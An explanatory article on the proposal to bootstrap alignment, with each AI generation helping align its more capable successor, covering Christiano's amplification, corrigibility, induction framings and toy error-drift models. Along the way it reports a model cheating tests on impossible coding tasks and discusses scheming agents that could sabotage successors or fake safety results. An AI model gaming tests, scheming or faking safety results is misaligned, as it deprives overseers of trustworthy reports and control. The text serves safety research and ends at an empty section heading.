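# The argument that each generation of AI can align the next

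## Aligning one generation of AI with the help of the last

Bootstrapping is the proposal to make very capable AI systems safe in stages. People first build a system that they can check reasonably well, then use it to help make a somewhat more capable system safe. They repeat this with each new system until they reach systems that no person could check unaided. Researchers have discussed versions of the idea for more than a decade. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute call the use of AI agents to automate this safety research a leading proposal for dealing with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They think the plan could go badly wrong.

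### Alignment, and why it gets harder to check

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what the people it serves intend, including when nobody can check. It is separate from ability, so a very capable system can still be badly aligned.

Developers build models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude in a fairly standard order. In pretraining, which takes months for a large model, a computer adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of text. The resulting model has a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions, so the developer trains it further on feedback. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people look at several answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer, and further training makes similar answers more likely.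 Then the developer tests the model, decides whether to release it, and starts work on a replacement. Here, a generation is one AI system in such a series, and its successor is the more capable system that replaces it. Companies actually run several models side by side and update them between launches, so this sequence is a simplification, but most of the literature relies on it.

Much of a model's alignment comes from the feedback stage, which works only if the person giving feedback can tell a good answer from a bad one. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, told Rob Wiblin in a 2023 interview that people could mostly do this for ChatGPT because its tasks were not very complex. He expected this to fail as systems took on work that people understand less well. Raters can penalise only the mistakes they notice, so a model may learn to avoid only the kind of mistake that people find.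 Its answers during training would look the same to raters as those of a model that had learned to avoid mistakes in general.

Leike described the underlying task as distinguishing a system that truly wants to help from one that pretends to while people are watching and does something else when they stop. The two behave identically under observation. Researchers have some advantages over a detective with a human suspect, because they can look inside the model, erase its memory, and compare its answers across many situations. But Leike conceded that such comparisons may show only that the model is a very consistent liar.

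The pretending case is called scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They cite an evaluation in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was given impossible coding tasks and tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. This is a failure of alignment, because people who ask for working code don't want a faked pass. But it need not involve a lasting hidden aim, and an isolated cheat does not count as scheming under their definition.

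Testing alignment directly would mean putting a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watching whether it does, which nobody can do safely. Researchers therefore use measurable proxies for alignment, such as a score on a test of honesty, a reading from a tool that inspects the model's internal activity, or a result from a smaller model that they deliberately gave a known flaw. Somebody then has to judge how far the proxy result applies to the powerful system, with no known correct answer to check that judgement against.

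Success is much easier to see in capability research than in alignment research. A developer trains a model, runs a benchmark, sees the score, changes something and tries again. Bowkis and colleagues emphasize this difference, and it explains why, in every later dispute about bootstrapping, people worry that the same AI labour might speed up capability research far more than alignment research.

### The idea in plain words

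Suppose the owner of a small bakery is poor at figures. She can still tell whether a bookkeeper is careful and honest, because the sums are simple enough for her to check. Some years later the firm needs an accountant, and she doesn't know how to judge one. The bookkeeper more or less does, so he helps choose the accountant and checks the first year's work. Later the accountant helps her choose a finance director, whose decisions she wouldn't understand. She ends up with a finance director she has some reason to trust but could never have vetted herself. This depends on the bookkeeper having been honest at the start, and on each of them being able to judge somebody a little more skilled than themselves. If either condition failed, she might not notice for years, because the books could still look fine.

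In the AI version, the older system would vet candidates and also help design the training that gives its successor its character. Bowkis and colleagues describe a procedure in which many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on techniques for aligning Agent N+1. Together they estimate how likely it is that Agent N+1 is free of scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. People hand over a larger share of the work in each round. Agent 0 must not be scheming, and the hope is that each gap in capability stays small enough that each agent can do the research needed to align the next.

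### Self-improvement, assistance and handing over

Discussions of bootstrapping often fail to distinguish between an AI improving its own abilities, an AI helping people with safety research, and an AI taking over the alignment of its successor.

Recursive self-improvement means an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, with the successor able to do the same in turn. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses the phrase in this full sense and adds that "we are not there yet". Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, traces the idea at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. People use the phrase loosely. Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, describes a working group in October 2026 whose members had to stop and ask each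 other what they meant by it. It is unclear whether the phrase covers cases where people still carry out some of the steps, which already happens, or cases where people only supply hardware and approve proposals. In the second case, they might lose track of what they were approving and let the process run on because the AI argued that it was safe. All of these definitions concern ability, and a system could make each successor cleverer without making it more faithful to anyone's intentions.

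AI systems already help with safety research, which is a more modest activity. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train away known faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one at a time. They reliably raised scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving the model's general ability. People had fixed the tests of whether a remedy worked in advance, so the results did not depend on the agents' own claims. An April 2026 experiment reported by Anthropic is closer to bootstrapping, because agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a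 week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People had also chosen both the problem and the scoring, which is the main reason this work counts as assistance.

If AI systems took over the alignment of their successors, they would make those choices as well. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a later stage in which agents invent new research approaches and metrics, and increasingly put together the overall case that the next system is safe, in terms that may become unfamiliar to people. Human researchers would then be in roughly the position of a funding body reading grant reports. Conitzer regards full automation of alignment research as a contradiction in terms, because building the automated researcher would be "the last bit of alignment work we do", after which the combined system is either aligned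 or not. He accepts that some automated process is better than none if self-improvement is going ahead anyway.

The bootstrapping argument is about how to get from assistance to that last arrangement without losing alignment on the way. Bootstrapping can in principle proceed without runaway self-improvement, but a system that can do alignment research can probably do ordinary machine-learning research too, so the two are hard to separate. In a July 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike responded to this problem by saying that a new pretraining run takes months, during which people can still use the current system. He added that alignment would gain more than capability research from equal amounts of automation, because far fewer people work on it. The reply was reasonable, but it assumes that both fields automate equally well, and the difference in feedback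 described above gives some reason to doubt that.

### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, who later ran language-model alignment work at OpenAI, developed the modern form of the idea in blog posts from 2014 onwards. The idea is that a person working with several copies of a modest AI system can judge more than they can alone, so that team can train a slightly better system and then repeat the process with it. He came to call this amplification and distillation.

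Gordon Worley named the general strategy in *Bootstrapped Alignment*, a short essay from early 2021. He started from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise hard for it. He argued that if developers align an AI by optimising towards a measured target, strong enough optimisation will make it drift away from what they wanted. He would have preferred a system that is aligned by design, perhaps with a mathematical proof, but he saw little progress towards one, and he did not think that the world would agree to stop building AI. The remaining option was to use a "weakly" aligned system, one too limited to cause a catastrophe, to help build a strongly aligned one. Worley said he disliked this conclusion. He also worried that developers might unknowingly build something too capable for its weak alignment. Unlike Bowkis and colleagues, he imagined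 a single leap from weak to strong alignment rather than a long series of small steps.

Leike turned the strategy into a research programme. In 2022 he proposed that people need only align a system well enough for it to do alignment research at about human level, and could then leave much of the remaining problem to it. OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when it announced a "superalignment" team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and set a four-year deadline, which falls in mid-2027. Leike expected the first automated researchers to work out how to align the next iteration of themselves, which would go further, rather than to solve superintelligence directly. He hoped the work might end in something with formal guarantees, but admitted that nobody knew what that would look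 like.

OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of forming it, after Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his group had at times struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to products, and he moved to Anthropic to continue similar work. The episode shows that a company's commitment to the safety half of the plan can lapse while its capability work carries on. It is little evidence about whether bootstrapping can work, since the team never got as far as trying it.

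### Why the question is now practical

In 2026 the leading companies began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August. The company said it now had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February, and used its own models to make the ratings. Claude also wrote more than 90% of the contributions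 to Anthropic's code in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which drew on the company's filing for a stock-market listing. In the filing, Anthropic also told investors that it uses each version of Claude to help build the next.

The code figure is the most quoted and probably the least informative. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a "contribution", and the data come from internal systems that no outsider has verified. In August Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Research evidently involves more than writing code. People now slow the work down. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry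 level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, which is a reason to let them decide more for themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

AI already assists with building the next generation on a large scale, but the two companies best placed to hand over the rest of the work say they cannot yet do so safely. OpenAI wrote in September that it does not yet know how to get safely to full, aligned self-improvement. In an amended version of its filing, which Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) covered in early November, Anthropic said that, given its expectations for future models, it might very soon reach the threshold in its own safety policy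 for a drastic acceleration of progress by AI. It also said that it does not expect to be able to let Claude build successive generations safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible.

Christiano argues that a system can reliably supervise another that is only slightly more capable, so supervision can improve as fast as ability does. Leike argues for delegating alignment research to AI systems, which need only be good enough at it to leave their successors better aligned than themselves. Bowkis and colleagues object that errors in AI-produced safety research could go unnoticed and leave everyone confident in a misaligned successor. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that AI abilities may at some point jump far ahead, which he calls a sharp left turn, and that the alignment of weaker systems would not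 carry over.

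## The argument written as an induction

These four positions are easier to compare when the argument is written as a proof by induction. Such a proof establishes that a claim is true of every item in an endless list by showing that it is true of the first item and that, whenever it is true of one item, it is also true of the next.

### The premises

Bowkis and colleagues number the agents (Agent N) so that each one's abilities stay the same until its successor replaces it. The argument then runs as follows.

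1. Base case: Agent 0 is not scheming, and people can judge its research well enough to rely on it when they assess Agent 1.
2. Step: if both of these things are true of Agent N, then Agent N and the people working with it can produce an Agent N+1 of which both are true, and can tell that they have done so.
3. Stopping point: after some finite number of rounds, the chain reaches an agent so capable that safety no longer depends on another round of the same kind.

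It follows that the last agent in the chain is not scheming, although no person could have established that by examining it unaided.

The requirement that people can judge each agent's research is easy to overlook, and Bowkis and colleagues put it in a footnote. If the next agent will also do alignment research, they write, the safety assessment must estimate both the chance that the agent is free of scheming and the chance that its research can support a sound assessment of the generation after that. Suppose Agent 1 is entirely honest but does its best work in concepts that nobody else can follow. Even if its report on Agent 2 is correct, the developer can't tell how much weight to give it, so the chain ends at Agent 1 although no agent has schemed.

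Mathematicians face the same difficulty when a statement is too weak to carry over from one case to the next, and they often solve it by proving a stronger one. Here the stronger claim is demanding. Whether an agent schemes is a fact about the agent, but whether people can judge its work also depends on their tools, expertise and time. People could lose that ability simply because the agents became more capable, even if the agents' goals stayed the same.

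The words "can tell" in the step also matter. Bowkis and colleagues want an assessment that shows low risk and is also calibrated, which means that of all the systems an assessor gives a 5% chance of scheming, about 5% do scheme. A calibrated assessment that shows high risk stops the chain, and the developer knows why, whereas an assessment that wrongly shows low risk leads the developer to deploy a misaligned agent with confidence. Calibration is harder to check here than in weather forecasting, where people can compare several years of forecasts with the actual weather. A chain of AI systems offers only a handful of cases, and a scheming agent would try to look safe.

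An ordinary induction needs no stopping point, because its steps are certain and its conclusion covers every number at once. In bootstrapping, each step carries some risk, and a fixed risk repeated without end will eventually lead to failure. Bowkis and colleagues describe a chain that leads towards an arbitrarily powerful system, with no last round. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay on handing safety work over to AI systems, the dangerous period does end, either when AI systems are capable enough to stabilise the situation easily or when rapid progress from better software alone runs out, whichever comes first. The formal guarantees Leike hopes for would provide another endpoint, since a method that provably worked at any level of ability would remove the need for fresh judgement in each round.

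The chain might need only a few rounds if each one could safely double how long an AI can work faithfully. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher whose plan was one of those that inspired the Agent N picture, illustrated this with a simulated researcher. The simulation does three months of faithful work and uses it to build a simulation that can do six months, which builds one that can do a year. Seven doublings turn three months into 32 years. Clymer offered this only as an illustration and did not expect developers to do it that way.

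### What the step takes for granted

Nearly all of the difficulty is in the step, which contains at least five assumptions.

The capability gap has to be small compared with what Agent N can work out, and a modest rise in test scores does not guarantee that. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a successor that learns to influence its own training, known as gradient hacking. Every earlier study that assumed this could not happen would then fail together, even if the successor were only slightly better at everything else.

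Agent N also has to be competent at aligning its successor. If it is honest but cannot find a way to do this, the developer is stuck but knows it. Redwood Research asks for more than technical skill. It wants AI systems to make good judgements in areas where feedback is poor or absent, and to deliberately improve this ability in their successors, because ordinary capability training may not. People could fill some gaps at first, for instance by making the strategic decisions until later systems can take them on.

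If people clear Agent 0 when it is scheming, it can sabotage the research on Agent 1. It can deliberately make Agent 1 bad and then help write the assessment that clears it, whereas a good Agent 0 only improves the odds that Agent 1 will be good. One failure is therefore likely to make every later round fail too.

The fourth assumption is that there is enough time to align each successor. Redwood Research uses the term "deference-goodness tax" for the effort spent keeping successors trustworthy, as a fraction of the effort spent making them more capable. The essay allows that this effort could be negligible or ten times the capability effort. Keeping the gap between generations small also takes more time, because a developer who halves the size of each step must take twice as many steps, each with its own research and assessment.

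Finally, "aligned" must mean the same thing in every round. Christiano proposed a way to achieve this in *Corrigibility* (2017). An agent is corrigible, in his broad sense, if it helps people to find and fix its mistakes, stay informed about what it does and remain in control. He pointed out that an ordinary agent would prefer successors that share its own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences would persist, whereas a corrigible agent would prefer successors that share its overseers' preferences. Even an agent with only a rough idea of what its overseers want can see that they would prefer a better approximation. Christiano could therefore describe good intentions as an "inductive invariant", a property that each step preserves.

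In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai questioned whether what people intend is as steady a target as it looks. People can be wrong about their own values. They may give too much weight to a current ideology or prefer advisers who agree with them, and they have little experience of messages that a powerful AI has optimised to persuade them. A chain of corrigible systems would follow such people faithfully. Dai concluded that corrigibility leads to good results only if people also tend to move towards better values over time. Part of this problem lies outside the induction, which concerns only whether AI systems will keep doing what people intend. But if the systems also influence what people intend, the target changes while the chain runs, and each round could look successful to the people judging it.

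### A comparison with human oversight

Under the three premises, each successor is safe in absolute terms. Clymer used his own induction to argue for a relative claim, that a society of AI agents left to carry out a long piece of safety work would stay as safe as it would have with human researchers overseeing it. His induction runs over time. At the start, the agents maintain their safety as well as people would. If they do so at any given moment, they will also do so at the next. They therefore do so until the work is finished.

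Clymer set two conditions. First, the agents must initially behave at least as safely as human researchers, which includes trying to stay safe. For example, they might question one another and use harder tests for hidden objectives as their work gets harder. Second, one agent's failures must be no more correlated with another agent's than with a human's. Clymer gives the example of a population of identical copies that encounters a seductive philosophical idea. The idea might spread like a virus and change all their values at once, whereas a human overseer might have noticed and intervened. Agents with sufficiently different weaknesses could also notice and intervene when others are affected. Copies of a single model have the same weights and training, so a developer who ran thousands of instances of its best system would probably fail to meet the second condition.

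The relative claim is easier to defend because it is weaker. If a chain under human oversight would end in disaster four times out of ten, an AI-run chain that does equally badly satisfies it. Clymer accepted this, saying that he was comparing keeping people in the loop with replacing them, and that the absolute level of risk would be hard to assess. That comparison is sensible for a developer who is going ahead in any case, but it is not enough to decide whether to go ahead.

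Another weakness is that human oversight gets worse as the work outgrows human understanding, which makes it easier for AI agents to match. Clymer himself described the end of that process, when agents complete 10,000 research tasks a day and a person still approves deployments but would not notice if the agents were faking their safety results. At that point "as safe as under human oversight" is a very low bar, so the claim is most likely to be true in the later rounds, when it offers the least reassurance.

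Clymer did give a reason for optimism in absolute terms, which depends on how errors build up from one round to the next. Three simple models make that question more precise. Their numbers are invented and do not estimate the risk of a real system.

### Illustration: independent failures

Suppose that each round has the same probability of going well, that the rounds are independent, and that one bad round ruins everything after it. The chance that the whole chain goes well is then the single-round probability raised to the power of the number of rounds. Over ten rounds, that chance is about 60% if each round has a 95% chance of going well, and about 90% if each has a 99% chance.

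These odds can arise without anyone making a mistake. A developer with perfectly calibrated assessments who deploys each new agent as soon as its estimated risk of scheming falls to 5% accepts the 60% odds.

Smaller steps help much only if the risk falls faster than the size of the step. If a developer splits each of the ten steps in two, and each half-step carries half the risk, there are now twenty rounds at 97.5%, and the chance of success is still 60%. If each half-step carried only a quarter of the original risk, the chance would rise to 78%. The case for small gaps therefore assumes that large jumps are disproportionately risky, which may well be true but needs its own argument.

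A chain can in principle go on forever and still have good odds of never failing, if the risk falls quickly enough from round to round. If the risk is 5% in the first round and halves every time, the chance that nothing ever goes wrong is about 90%. An improving process might therefore not need a stopping point, but a process does need one if its risk stays low without falling.

Real rounds are probably not independent. Suppose every round relies on the same assumption about how AI systems work, this assumption has a 95% chance of being right, and nothing else can go wrong. The chance that all ten rounds succeed is then 95%, much higher than the 60% for independent rounds. But the 95% estimate may be too high, because ten studies within a round that all rely on the assumption can look like ten separate reasons for confidence.

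### Illustration: drift with correction

The first model treats each round as a success or a failure. Many of the worries about bootstrapping concern something more gradual, in which each agent is slightly further than the last from what people wanted. Let e(n) stand for the error in Agent n, on a scale where 0 means that it pursues exactly what people originally intended and 1 means that its aims have nothing in common with theirs. Nobody can measure this quantity directly, but a simple rule can describe how it changes:

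e(n+1) = r·e(n) + d

Here d is the new error that each round introduces, and r is the share of the old error that survives the attempt to correct it. If r is 0.5, each generation removes half of the error it inherited. If r is 1, it passes the error on unchanged, and if r is above 1, it makes the error worse.

It matters that e measures the distance from the original intention and not from the previous agent, because a developer who compared each agent only with its predecessor might see a small, acceptable difference every time while the total drift grew. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for monitoring models that improve themselves, likewise bases its drift score on a comparison with the initial model, so that noisy changes between cycles cannot mask a slow cumulative shift.

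Start with no error at all and let every round add 0.02.

| Share of error passed on (r) | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | settles at 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.18 | settles at 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | rises by 0.02 a round |
| 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.52 | off the scale | rises faster and faster |

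All four chains look identical after one round. After ten, the worst has thirteen times the error of the best, even though every round added the same amount of new error.

When r is below 1, the error settles at d/(1 − r), where each round removes as much error as it adds. One reply to Dai's essay made a similar point, suggesting that a process that starts close enough to good reasoning might eliminate mistakes faster than it introduces new ones. But a self-correcting chain can still settle at an error that is too high. With an r of 0.9, the error settles at 0.20, five times as high as with an r of 0.5.

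The value of r also determines how good the base case has to be. Suppose that Agent 0 begins with a substantial error of 0.3. If r is 0.5, almost none of that initial error remains after ten rounds, and the total is 0.04, as before. If r is 1, all of it remains, and the total is 0.50. People who think a rough first system is good enough are therefore assuming that each generation will correct much of the error it inherits. Redwood Research makes this assumption openly, saying that the first systems need not be perfectly aligned or perfectly wise, as long as they are good enough to make their successors better.

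r could plausibly be below, equal to or above 1. Christiano's corrigible agent, which wants its successors to be closer to the overseer's preferences, gives an r below 1. His ordinary agent, which copies its own preferences faithfully, gives an r of exactly 1. r could exceed 1 if agents began to design the measures of alignment themselves. A flaw in such a measure would affect all later research that optimised against it, and more capable agents would exploit it more thoroughly.

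A single number for the error also hides differences between aspects of alignment, because correction may work well on some and badly on others. Suppose that one kind of error has an r of 0.5 and another an r of 1.2. After ten rounds the first is 0.04 and the second is 0.52. If the developer's tests detect only the first kind, the chain looks excellent. Undetected errors are likely to have a high r, since nobody is trying to correct them.

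### Illustration: a limit to correction

In the second model, correction works equally well however large the error is. That is unlikely, because the correction comes partly from the agent itself. An agent that is slightly wrong about what people want may still help them correct the error, but one that is badly wrong may resist.

Clymer compared this to a ball in a bowl. Each new generation faces slightly unfamiliar tasks, which nudge the ball. If the nudge is slight, the ball rolls back towards the centre as the agents find and repair whatever has broken. If it is hard enough, the ball goes over the rim. Clymer used the comparison to answer an objection he had raised himself, that dividing one large change into many small ones sounds like magic because the errors left over at each step might add up to the same total. He wrote that he didn't know whether the picture holds in practice.

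Christiano had used a similar image in 2017. He thought that people who expect any false move to lead to disaster imagine AI systems walking along a balance beam, and he compared corrigible systems to ones walking along the bottom of a ravine. Corrigible systems would correct gradual drift in their values unless it grew large enough to disrupt corrigibility itself. He admitted that this was a simplification, because some changes that look small would still tip a system off the beam. Developers would have to design agents whose likely successors all stay in the ravine.

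For example, suppose r is 0.5 when the error is below 0.10 and 1.2 when it is above. If each round adds 0.02 of new error, the chain settles at 0.04, as before. If one round then adds 0.07 instead, perhaps because the new agent is much more capable than its predecessor, the error rises to 0.09. That is still below 0.10, so the error returns to about 0.04 within a few rounds. But if that round adds 0.10, the error rises to 0.12, and after five more rounds that each add the usual 0.02, it reaches 0.45.

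With a limit of this kind, the base case matters again, because an Agent 0 with an error of 0.09 recovers while one with an error of 0.11 gets steadily worse. The first system doesn't have to be perfect, but its developers have to know which side of the limit it is on, and a test at the start might not distinguish 0.09 from 0.11.

The limit also connects this picture to the model of independent failures. If ordinary errors are always corrected, they can be ignored, and only the chance in each round of an error too large to correct matters. This is why Christiano says a basin lets people think about failures as discrete events. The 95% and 99% figures make sense as yes-or-no chances only if something like this basin exists.

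### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute about bootstrapping comes from different views of r, d and the limit. Christiano expects a low r and a distant limit, because he thinks an agent needs only a rough grasp of people's preferences to know that they want to be able to correct it. Soares expects a round in which abilities jump ahead and d is so large that it pushes the system past the limit, however well earlier rounds went. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hidden errors, which could lead the developer to believe r is low while an important part of the error passes to the next generation uncorrected. Clymer's relative induction requires only that r is no higher with AI agents in charge than with people in charge. If r were 1.2 in both cases, his claim would be true and the chain would still fail.

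Redwood Research's essay is more tentative. It calls the bowl a "Basin of Good Deference" and requires the basin to cover wisdom and competence as well as corrigibility. The author is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but is unclear on how it works or how easy it is to get into. The author thinks the more plausible worry is that the basin exists but is very hard to reach. In the terms of the last model, this worry is about where the limit lies compared with the best Agent 0 anyone can build.

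A developer could in principle measure these values in the early rounds, but they may change as the agents improve. Suppose that r is 0.5 for the first five rounds, while people can still follow the work, and 1.2 afterwards. After five rounds the error is just under 0.04 and seems to be levelling off, as it would in a safe chain, but by the tenth round it is about 0.25. Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors and now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, identified a gap in the evidence at roughly this point in a June 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. According to Reed (2026), he thinks that the companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence that they will keep working through the transition from human-level systems to more capable ones.

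## The case from supervision: a system can oversee one slightly more capable

Irving's doubt is about the stage when people can no longer judge the work unaided. To get through that stage, Christiano proposes that an overseer can be less able than the system it oversees, as long as it has more time or help. A person with an hour and several assistants can often judge what a slightly quicker mind produced in a minute.

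Ordinary experience offers some support for the idea that judging is easier than doing. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that an amateur Go player can't evaluate professional moves but can guess which of two professionals is better by watching them play one game. Computer science has a more precise version of the idea. Finding a round trip that passes through every town on a map exactly once can take impractically long, while checking a proposed trip takes moments. Most computer scientists believe that many such problems, in a class called NP, are harder to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) uses this comparison to support the assumption that evaluating outcomes is easier than producing them. But the comparison covers only problems with a definite test of success, which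 alignment lacks.

### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano described the mechanism in 2014 using two characters, a human overseer called Hugh and an AI assistant called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano called such a system approval-directed, in contrast to a goal-directed one, which pursues an objective of its own. Arthur wouldn't lie to Hugh, for example, because Hugh would give lying a low rating.

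Hugh can't sensibly rate a piece of computer code that he doesn't understand, so Christiano lets him ask for help. When Hugh has to rate a proposed action, he consults another copy of Arthur. Hugh oversees that copy in the same way, again with Arthur's help, and so on without end. Nobody has to carry out all these consultations, because Arthur can learn from examples. Each time Arthur proposes an action, there is some chance that the developers ask Hugh to rate it, and they train a model on those ratings to predict how he would rate the other actions.

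At first Arthur has learned nothing, so the ratings reflect only Hugh's judgement. Arthur learns from these ratings and becomes a useful adviser. With Arthur's advice, Hugh is a more capable overseer and rates actions better than he could alone. Arthur then improves again by learning from the better ratings. Christiano expected Arthur to keep improving until the available technology, rather than the overseer's ability, set the limit.

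Hugh rates an action before anyone sees how it turns out. A system that learns only from results might find a strategy that nobody understands and that merely produces results people like. On the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind described a recent method with a similar purpose, which trains a system to pursue only strategies that people can understand and oversee, partly by restricting how far ahead it plans. Lindner agreed with his interviewer that the method mostly addresses bad behaviour that training rewards. It does much less about scheming, and the same is true of Hugh's ratings.

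### ALBA, amplification and distillation

In 2016 Christiano set out a more explicit proposal called ALBA. A person first trains an agent to choose the actions that would get the best immediate feedback from that person. The agent's decisions are no better than the person's, because the person's feedback defines what counts as good, but the agent makes them much faster. Many copies of the agent, perhaps with the person's help, then work together on each decision. This team is slow but decides better than the person or a single copy could, and its feedback trains the next agent.

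Iterated amplification and distillation is a more general form of the same loop. Amplification means combining a person and many copies of the current agent into a team that makes better decisions but works more slowly. Distillation means training a new, fast agent to reproduce what that team does. Copies of the new agent then form the next team with the person.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure used the network many times to find better ones. The network then learned to predict the moves the search chose, which made the next search stronger. But the rules of Go determine who has won, which gave the program an outside check on its play. Amplification has no such check. Its only standard is the way the person divides up questions and combines the answers, so the agent learns any mistakes in that method.

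A reader can accept the idea of an approval-directed agent and still doubt iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) as a way to build one. The essay *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* addresses such readers and treats the two ideas as separate foundations of Christiano's work.

### Two rounds with ten boxes

This example simplifies a puzzle from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). Ten numbered boxes each contain a slip of paper with the number of another box. A player opens a box, goes to the box named on the slip, and repeats this. The question is where the player will be after a given number of moves. Suppose the slips lead from 1 to 4, 9, 2, 7, 10, 5, 3, 6, 8 and back to 1. Hugh has time to open only two boxes per question. The agent can see inside all ten, but the slips change with every question,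 so it can't memorise the answers.

Hugh first works alone. When asked for two moves from box 1, he opens box 1 and reads 4, then opens box 4 and reads 9. The developers train Agent 1 on many such answers until it gives them immediately.

In the first round, Hugh has to say where four moves from box 1 lead. Without opening any boxes himself, he asks one copy of Agent 1 for two moves from box 1 and gets 9, then asks another copy for two moves from box 9 and gets 7, which is the right answer. The developers train Agent 2 on answers Hugh reached this way, and it learns to give four-move answers directly.

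In the second round, the question is where eight moves from box 1 lead. Hugh asks one copy of Agent 2 where four moves from box 1 lead and gets 7, then asks another where four moves from box 7 lead and gets 6. He answers 6, which is right. Following the slips himself would have meant opening eight boxes. Agent 3 learns from these answers.

Agent 1 imitates one person. Agent 2 imitates Hugh working with two copies of Agent 1, in effect a team of three. Agent 3 imitates a team of seven, in which four people open two boxes each and three combine the results. If Hugh always uses two copies of the previous agent, Agent n imitates a team of 2ⁿ − 1 people. Agent 20 would imitate a team of more than a million, but it wouldn't consult any of them, because distillation trains it to produce the team's answer directly.

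Christiano and colleagues tested this loop on five such puzzles, including one with 64 boxes and up to 63 moves, using a short program in Hugh's place. Amplification solved every puzzle, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with a network trained on the correct answers. It used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, depending on the puzzle, whereas the comparison network needed tens of millions of correct answers. The experiment shows that the loop can train stably without an outside score. Christiano and his co-authors warned that it did not show whether people can divide up interesting real tasks, since their program divided every puzzle perfectly.

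### What each round has to preserve

A round succeeds only if the team is more capable than one copy of the agent, the team is aligned whenever its members are, and the next agent keeps both the team's ability and its alignment, including in situations that never came up in training.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the gain in ability can be small. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the next agent still has something to learn from. But there has to be some gain every time. Christiano used the word "obstruction" for a dividing line between weaker and stronger systems that no team from below the line can cross, however its members cooperate. The box puzzle has no such line, because any journey can be split in half. Real tasks can be harder to divide. In the paper's example, Hugh compares two designs for a public transport system. He could divide the comparison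 into questions about usefulness, cost and risk, and then divide cost into construction, maintenance and disruption, but he would still have to weigh the answers against one another, which calls for value judgements. Some tasks, such as inventing the concept that makes a hard problem tractable, might not divide at all.

Errors can also build up through imitation. Suppose Agent 1 gets 1% of its two-move answers wrong. A four-move answer needs two correct answers, so Hugh's team is right about 98% of the time. If training passes on these errors unchanged and adds no new ones, accuracy falls to 96% at eight moves and about 72% at 64. In the earlier model of drift, this is an r of 2, because every round doubles the error. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this effect: the team was always slightly less accurate on harder questions than the agent was on easier ones.

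Training can counteract some of this. Scattered mistakes follow no pattern, so a network that has learned the general rule tends not to reproduce them. The method for dividing the question can also include checks. In another puzzle, finding the shortest path between two points, the program compared the agent's suggested next stop with an alternative and kept whichever seemed closer to the destination. But if the agent keeps making the same mistake, its successor will probably learn it as part of the rule, and a check will catch it only if somebody thought to look for that kind of mistake.

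Rare inputs are a harder problem. An agent can score well in training and still do something terrible in a situation that comes up one time in a million, because such a rare failure hardly changes its average score. Christiano suggested searching deliberately for inputs that cause bad behaviour, proving mathematically that some behaviours can't occur, and examining the agent's internal workings, but he did not claim that any of these methods was ready.

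### Debate and recursive reward modelling

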